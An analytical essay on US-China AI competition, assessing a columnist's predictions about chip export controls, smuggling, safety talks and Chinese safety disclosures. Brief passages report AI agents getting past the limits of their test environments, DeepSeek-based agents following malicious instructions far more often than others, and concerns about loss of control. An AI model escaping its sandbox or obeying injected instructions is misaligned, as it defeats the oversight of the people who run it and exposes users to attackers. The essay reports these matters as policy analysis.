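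A printed die may not become a finished AI chip, because some dies are faulty and the good ones need high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted that memory in December 2024, after Chinese companies had had months to stockpile it. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former American official Chris McGuire argued that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. He and AEI could both be right, because China could make millions of chips while Nvidia's improve faster. Thorbecke's two-year prediction runs until 2027, and whether it comes true will depend on what counts as a "viable" alternative.

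The sides also disagree about whether American pressure caused any of this. Brookings argued in August 2025 that denying China chips pushes it to build its own industry. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* replies that Beijing had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on semiconductors over at least 25 years, and that cutting it off from better technology can only hinder the effort. Thorbecke's view lies between them. Beijing's response when Washington offered the chips back suggests that Culpium is closer to the truth.

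### Security as a bargaining point

Thorbecke had already seen the security dispute over TikTok become a negotiation. In September 2024 she argued that Beijing cared more about keeping the app's valuable algorithm than about reassuring foreign investors. That December, with TikTok facing an American ban and China targeting Nvidia, she warned that companies on both sides were getting caught in the conflict. Trump then extended TikTok's deadline and used the app as leverage in the tariff dispute. By September 2025 she was writing about a "win-win" deal, more than five years after Trump first raised the idea of a ban on national security grounds.

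The H20 went through the same process in a few months. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion after the April ban. In July the Commerce Department reversed itself and promised licences, and Trump later defended the decision by calling the chip "obsolete". In August he confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales. Fortune wrote that this turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that other industries might follow. Sobolik, of the Hudson Institute, argued that the administration had sabotaged its own AI strategy, which had called for stronger chip controls less than a month earlier.

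China then rejected the chips. On 31 July its cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) notes that an American congressman had proposed in May that Nvidia build tracking functions into its chips to prevent smuggling. The proposal was meant to help enforce the controls, but it may have made the chips less welcome in China. The authorities told Chinese AI companies not to buy the H20. According to Brookings, Nvidia sold no H20s after the reversal and stopped making them.

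Thorbecke was right that the H20 would become a concession. But she had also written in April that Beijing "desperately wants" AI chips, and the government's refusal is evidence against that. Her June column was more accurate because it distinguished Chinese companies, which would gladly buy from Nvidia, from Xi, who wanted them to use Chinese chips.

In December 2025, Washington agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, roughly six times as capable as the H20 according to the Taipei Times, with the government taking a 25 per cent share. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supported the sales because they would take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, fund Nvidia's research and keep Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. It opposed the government's share because it would work against those aims. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*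 (2026) describes the rule of 13 January 2026 that formalised the policy, and asks what the controls are now supposed to achieve. The Commerce Department has since considered licences for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*.

Brookings found that Nvidia had still sold no H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May 2026. China's shortage of Nvidia chips has been partly Beijing's choice since the summer of 2025, which makes the controls' effect harder to measure.

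### Smuggling and the turn of late 2026

Companies that cannot buy a chip legally can smuggle it or rent it abroad. SemiAnalysis found that re-exported H100s were available in China in significant quantities, though far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to a jump in H100 shipments to Singapore, which accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's projected revenue, and linked the jump to Chinese companies using chips remotely through cloud services. That share is weak evidence of smuggling, since remote use was legal and Nvidia reports revenue by billing location. The House of Representatives passed a bill to regulate remote access in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate.

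On 16 November 2026, the administration announced restrictions on overseas data centres and measures against smuggling, PBS News reported in *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026). By then Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal that had led Huang to resign, and the board reinstated him a week later. Pressure for tighter rules predated the scandal. White House officials had sent Congress comments on export control measures for the annual defence bill in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations.

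Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December. He apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) adds that he said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. His admission shows that chips are getting past the controls. It also suggests that the controls restrict supply, since smugglers had found little demand while the A800 and H800 were legal.

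Thorbecke's warning about losing both contests now looks too gloomy about chip controls. Washington spent more than a year loosening them and then began tightening them again. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks further restrictions have become more likely, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) expect the pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips. The reversals may have done more lasting damage to trust. In July 2025 Thorbecke described how Washington imposed controls on chip-design software and lifted them within a month. She thought this would only convince Beijing that it could be cut off at any moment.

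### Banning DeepSeek

In a February 2025 column republished by The Edge Singapore, Thorbecke predicted that the United States would sooner or later impose a sweeping crackdown on DeepSeek. Regulators in Italy, Taiwan and Texas had already begun to restrict DeepSeek, which stored users' data on Chinese servers. She argued that Washington could ban the app, but programmers around the world would keep adapting the technology because DeepSeek had released its weights and a paper explaining most of its methods. She acknowledged that a ban could be called fair because China blocks most American platforms, but she wanted the United States to embrace open-source AI instead.

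The technology did spread, as American start-ups' use of Chinese models shows. The sweeping crackdown took longer than she expected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI, Jensen Huang says open-source models* that in July 2026 the rise of cheap, capable Chinese models was alarming Washington, and that Huang was urging officials to embrace models like Kimi. He has a commercial interest in this too, because even free models run on chips.

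A ban could discourage people from using a model even if copies of it survive. A bank or a defence contractor with a copy on its own servers would stop using it if doing so risked a fine, and might never adopt the next version. Such a ban would deny American companies access to cheap models that their competitors abroad could still use.

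## AI safety and regulation: is China a reason to hold back?

Since September 2024, Thorbecke has rejected the argument that strict American rules would give China the lead in AI, but her reasons have changed. At first she pointed out that China was advancing quickly under strict rules of its own. By late 2026 she relied more on the idea that Beijing also fears losing control of AI, which gives the two governments something to discuss.

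### Chinese rules as an example

Thorbecke's September 2024 column, which the Taipei Times carried, appeared the same month OpenAI released models that could reason through hard maths and coding problems. OpenAI acknowledged that the models raised the risk of someone using AI to create biological weapons, yet the United States had no federal AI regulation. California's legislature had just approved a bill that would make companies liable if their tools caused "severe harm". OpenAI opposed the bill, and an open letter from AI entrepreneurs and researchers warned that it would let "places like China take the lead". The governor later vetoed it.

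Thorbecke answered that China was advancing despite heavy oversight and American efforts to deny it chips. China's 2022 rules on deepfakes protect people whose likeness is used without consent and require labels on digitally altered content. Interim rules on generative AI require developers to tell the government how they train their algorithms. Their models must also pass safety tests, which partly check that the output fits socialist values. Chinese courts have protected artists from copyright infringement and voice actors from exploitation. Regulators dropped some of the most demanding requirements after companies objected, and Thorbecke took this as a sign that a government can supervise an industry and still work with it.

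Thorbecke acknowledged that an autocracy can impose rules more easily, and that Beijing's motives include keeping the Communist Party in power. She advised Washington to pass narrow laws against known risks and work with companies on guardrails for more distant dangers.

Other columns from that period also favor addressing known harms. Thorbecke wrote that month about deepfake pornography in South Korea and wanted the AI industry to develop safeguards. In a column on Malaysia's plans to regulate social media, she supported action against online abuse but worried that governments could misuse such powers. In June 2025 she presented a Japanese researcher's argument that people should build a symbiotic relationship with intelligent machines instead of fearing them. In her 2026 columns, she is noticeably more worried about what AI systems might do by themselves.

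### Visibility instead of trust

The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years. They agreed to resume them during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* by Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had supported putting AI on the agenda for that visit because the latest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, Chinese models would probably soon match them, and criminals could misuse either country's models anywhere. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported a more self-interested reason from former American officials, who thought the talks would show Washington where China was advancing and vulnerable.

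In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, published on 10 September, Thorbecke set a modest goal for the talks. She wanted each side to learn enough about the other's fears about AI, and what it is doing about them, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for "reckless acceleration". Without that knowledge, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told her, he expects each government to assume that the other is sacrificing safety to win. Thorbecke did not expect the two sides to trust each other or sign a sweeping accord.

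Some of this exchange can happen without formal diplomacy. Officials attend Track 1.5 talks in a private capacity, while only non-government experts take part in Track 2 talks. Thorbecke counted a dozen such discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023 and wanted many more. These talks can continue even when relations between governments are bad. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, and discusses AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks as concerns both countries share.

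Thorbecke also wanted the official talks to exclude chips and tariffs, so that neither side could trade safety promises for commercial favours. Washington had already bargained over chips, and the subjects have proved hard to separate. Treasury Secretary Bessent presented the AI talks, along with trade and investment, as the main achievements of the May visit. He has also accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property through distillation, or training a model on the output of someone else's model.

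Beijing worries that safety talks are another way to hold China back. This worry appeared on a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV before the talks. In July Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control", but objected to "overstretching the national security concept". The suspicion is reasonable, because Washington has used national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and an agreement to stop where both countries now stand would preserve the American lead. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development while warning about Chinese dominance. Chinese state media called this a "Cold War playbook", according to Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety*, a collection of views from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

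But the American government wasn't asking for restraint. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reported that Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. A president who wanted to use safety rules to contain China probably wouldn't have said that. The proposals for a slowdown came mostly from companies and researchers, and Beijing could listen to them without conceding anything to Washington.

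### The WeChat flaw and "pace the frontier"

Five days later, in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, Thorbecke described how Chinese officials rank the dangers. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an essay in which he worried most about deepfakes, influence operations and other threats to social stability, and then about cyberattacks that would expose personal information. The essay did not mention human extinction.

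Thorbecke's example of cooperation involved both kinds of threat. Calif, a security company in Palo Alto, had used AI tools to build an attack on WeChat, an app that more than a billion people use to chat, pay and run businesses. The attack could take full control of an account in seconds, while the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. Calif reported the flaw to WeChat's owner, Tencent, whose engineers fixed it quickly. Thorbecke concluded that Americans and Chinese can share information about risks in a way both governments could accept.

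Disclosure was easy in the WeChat case, though, because Tencent wanted the flaw fixed and Calif lost nothing by reporting it. A laboratory that reports a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model would also show its rivals how strong the model is. Tencent's quick repair is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would make that kind of disclosure.

In the same column, Thorbecke attacked Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier", which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had supported. More than a thousand people, many of them from leading AI companies, had signed a statement in favour. Thorbecke called the phrase "incredibly hollow" because few of its supporters seemed to know what it meant. She thought a vague call to slow down was a feeble response if they really believed that self-improving AI could end humanity. She wanted governments to demand "maximum transparency" about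 present risks instead.

Some supporters of restraint have been more precise, focusing on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems. Emily Otto, a CEPA fellow, expects that either country would frantically try to stop this process once it realised that its own imprecise instructions were leading to catastrophe. Otto would act before then by banning American laboratories from fully automating their research and development, and by isolating the networks on which they train and test advanced AI. A regulator could enforce such rules, and they address a danger that transparency alone does not, since two governments could follow each other's work closely and still both lose control of it.

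The harder problem is China's part in any slowdown. Chinese models are only months behind, so the United States would lose its lead in a long pause unless China paused too. Amodei's plan therefore required Chinese cooperation. But in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Anthropic had said in June that slowing down would probably be good but extraordinarily difficult to enforce. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) largely agreed with Thorbecke that neither country was ready to slow down, but that they had plenty to talk about.

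### Chinese agents and Framework 3.0

By early October Thorbecke was writing about dangers from China's own systems, arguing in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that serious incidents with Chinese agents would probably happen eventually because Chinese companies were investing heavily in agents and competing at a frantic pace. Agents from both American and Chinese developers had already got past the limits of their test environments. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder described agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

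Thorbecke's main evidence of official concern was the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. The Chinese government issued it on 14 September at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the framework, the government warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about the possibility that AI could exceed human control. The framework was published in both Chinese and English, and Thorbecke thought it was clearly written with Western readers in mind.

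In December she wrote that version 3.0 "explicitly adds" the risk of losing control, which makes the change look more sudden than it was. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0, a year earlier, alongside the Party's long-standing attention to political content. In February 2026 a state-affiliated think tank also added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the World Internet Conference in late 2025, mainly experts still raised the dangers of frontier AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Xi's remarks on human control in July suggest that top politicians have since taken up the subject.

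Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown too. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. That supports Thorbecke's figure of roughly 60 per cent growth, though the counts are small and cover only two months.

### The summits of September and November

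Shortly before Xi visited Washington in late September, Kevin Allison of CEPA predicted that the visit would produce a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks "at best". The result was roughly what he predicted. The governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither agreed to slow down. Trump had written before the visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasted these private talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

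Thorbecke doubted that the incident channel would be enough. During the spy-balloon crisis of 2023, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, and Beijing declined the call. Governments also use such a line only after something has gone wrong, and their officials may not understand the technology well enough to help. She thought companies and researchers would achieve more by exchanging information directly.

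Others think Washington should expect even less from Beijing. Chris McGuire, the former official who doubted that Huawei could catch Nvidia, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. A full arms control treaty would be harder to verify for AI than for missiles, which inspectors can count. AI depends on computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and NIPP, an American defence policy institute, argues that arms control was never designed for these. A country that kept its promises could fall behind one that trained a forbidden model in an ordinary-looking data centre. Elly Rostoum of CEPA says that little survives of the deal China and the United States made in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other.

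*Red Lines*, an assessment of systems from seven Chinese developers, raises a different objection, that Chinese AI is itself a threat. It includes the finding that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so their weak safeguards are also a reason to press Chinese developers to improve them.

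All this is good evidence against relying on Beijing's word, but Thorbecke doesn't propose that. Her disagreement with McGuire is about chips. McGuire expects pressure to change Beijing's calculations, while Thorbecke expects it to confirm the suspicion that safety is a pretext. Beijing turned down Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, which suggests that access to chips gives Washington less leverage than McGuire assumes.

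Trump and Xi met again in November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported the results with some sarcasm. China's official account had one line on AI, calling for better communication, the prevention of security risks and human control. Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, which Thorbecke called "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". Her test in September was whether each side would know more about the other's fears and precautions, and nothing the leaders announced shows that it does.

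### What Chinese companies disclose

In the December column, Thorbecke looked for progress in companies instead. Tencent had published an 81-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. The card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3's weights in stages after security reviews, and Alibaba had kept its more powerful model closed. A Shanghai laboratory had tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

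DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of V4 Pro, and Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the terms. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. These are sensible protections for an assessment that DeepSeek paid for. The assessment appeared on 26 November. If "0813" in the model's name stands for 13 August, users waited more than three months for it.

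China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises SemiAnalysis's review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Thorbecke described these releases as "accompanied by" a safety report, but only nine models, or 1.1 per cent of the total, had results available at or before launch. In September she had used a more favourable figure from Concordia AI, which found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations alongside at least one release in the past year. That measure counts a company with dozens of models even if it published an evaluation with only one of them.

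These figures weaken her 2024 argument. If half of China's leading developers published no evaluation with any model in a year, China's progress cannot show that thorough public testing is affordable, because most of its companies have not done it. They may test privately, and Chinese law requires some tests before release. But the rules Thorbecke cited in 2024 dealt mostly with labels, consent, copyright and political content, whereas the California bill concerned catastrophic harm. A company can filter its chatbot's answers about politics without learning whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

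China has also been slow to address the newer dangers in binding law. The framework is a policy document, and the AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law created no new binding obligations for developers, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explained. We also don't know how fast Chinese AI would have advanced with fewer rules. Thorbecke attributed some of its delay to export controls, but regulation may have contributed too.

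A narrower version of her argument holds up. Chinese developers are regulated, though the American objection often assumes otherwise, and they have stayed within months of the frontier while obeying rules that many American companies would resent. Carr (2026) made a similar point in September in *As US tech leaders call for rules on AI, China already has*. Their record is good evidence against the claim that any American rule would be fatal, but it does little to answer objections to a burdensome one, such as a ban on fully automated AI research.

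Better evidence that safety rules can work may come from the West. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five American developers had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, so American companies aren't a good model either. Still, the timing suggests legal deadlines push companies to disclose more.

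Thorbecke's argument in December no longer depends on how much Chinese rules burden companies. She thinks the Party's obsession with control gives it little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that could threaten its power, and that Chinese and American self-interest may achieve more than an accord. She doubts that the companies' recent steps will be enough, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* provides evidence for that doubt. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the models it monitors, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Chinese officials have now announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. If the legislation requires developers to test for loss of control before release, and they still keep pace with American companies, China will be what Thorbecke took it for in 2024, an example of a country that regulates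 AI without falling behind.
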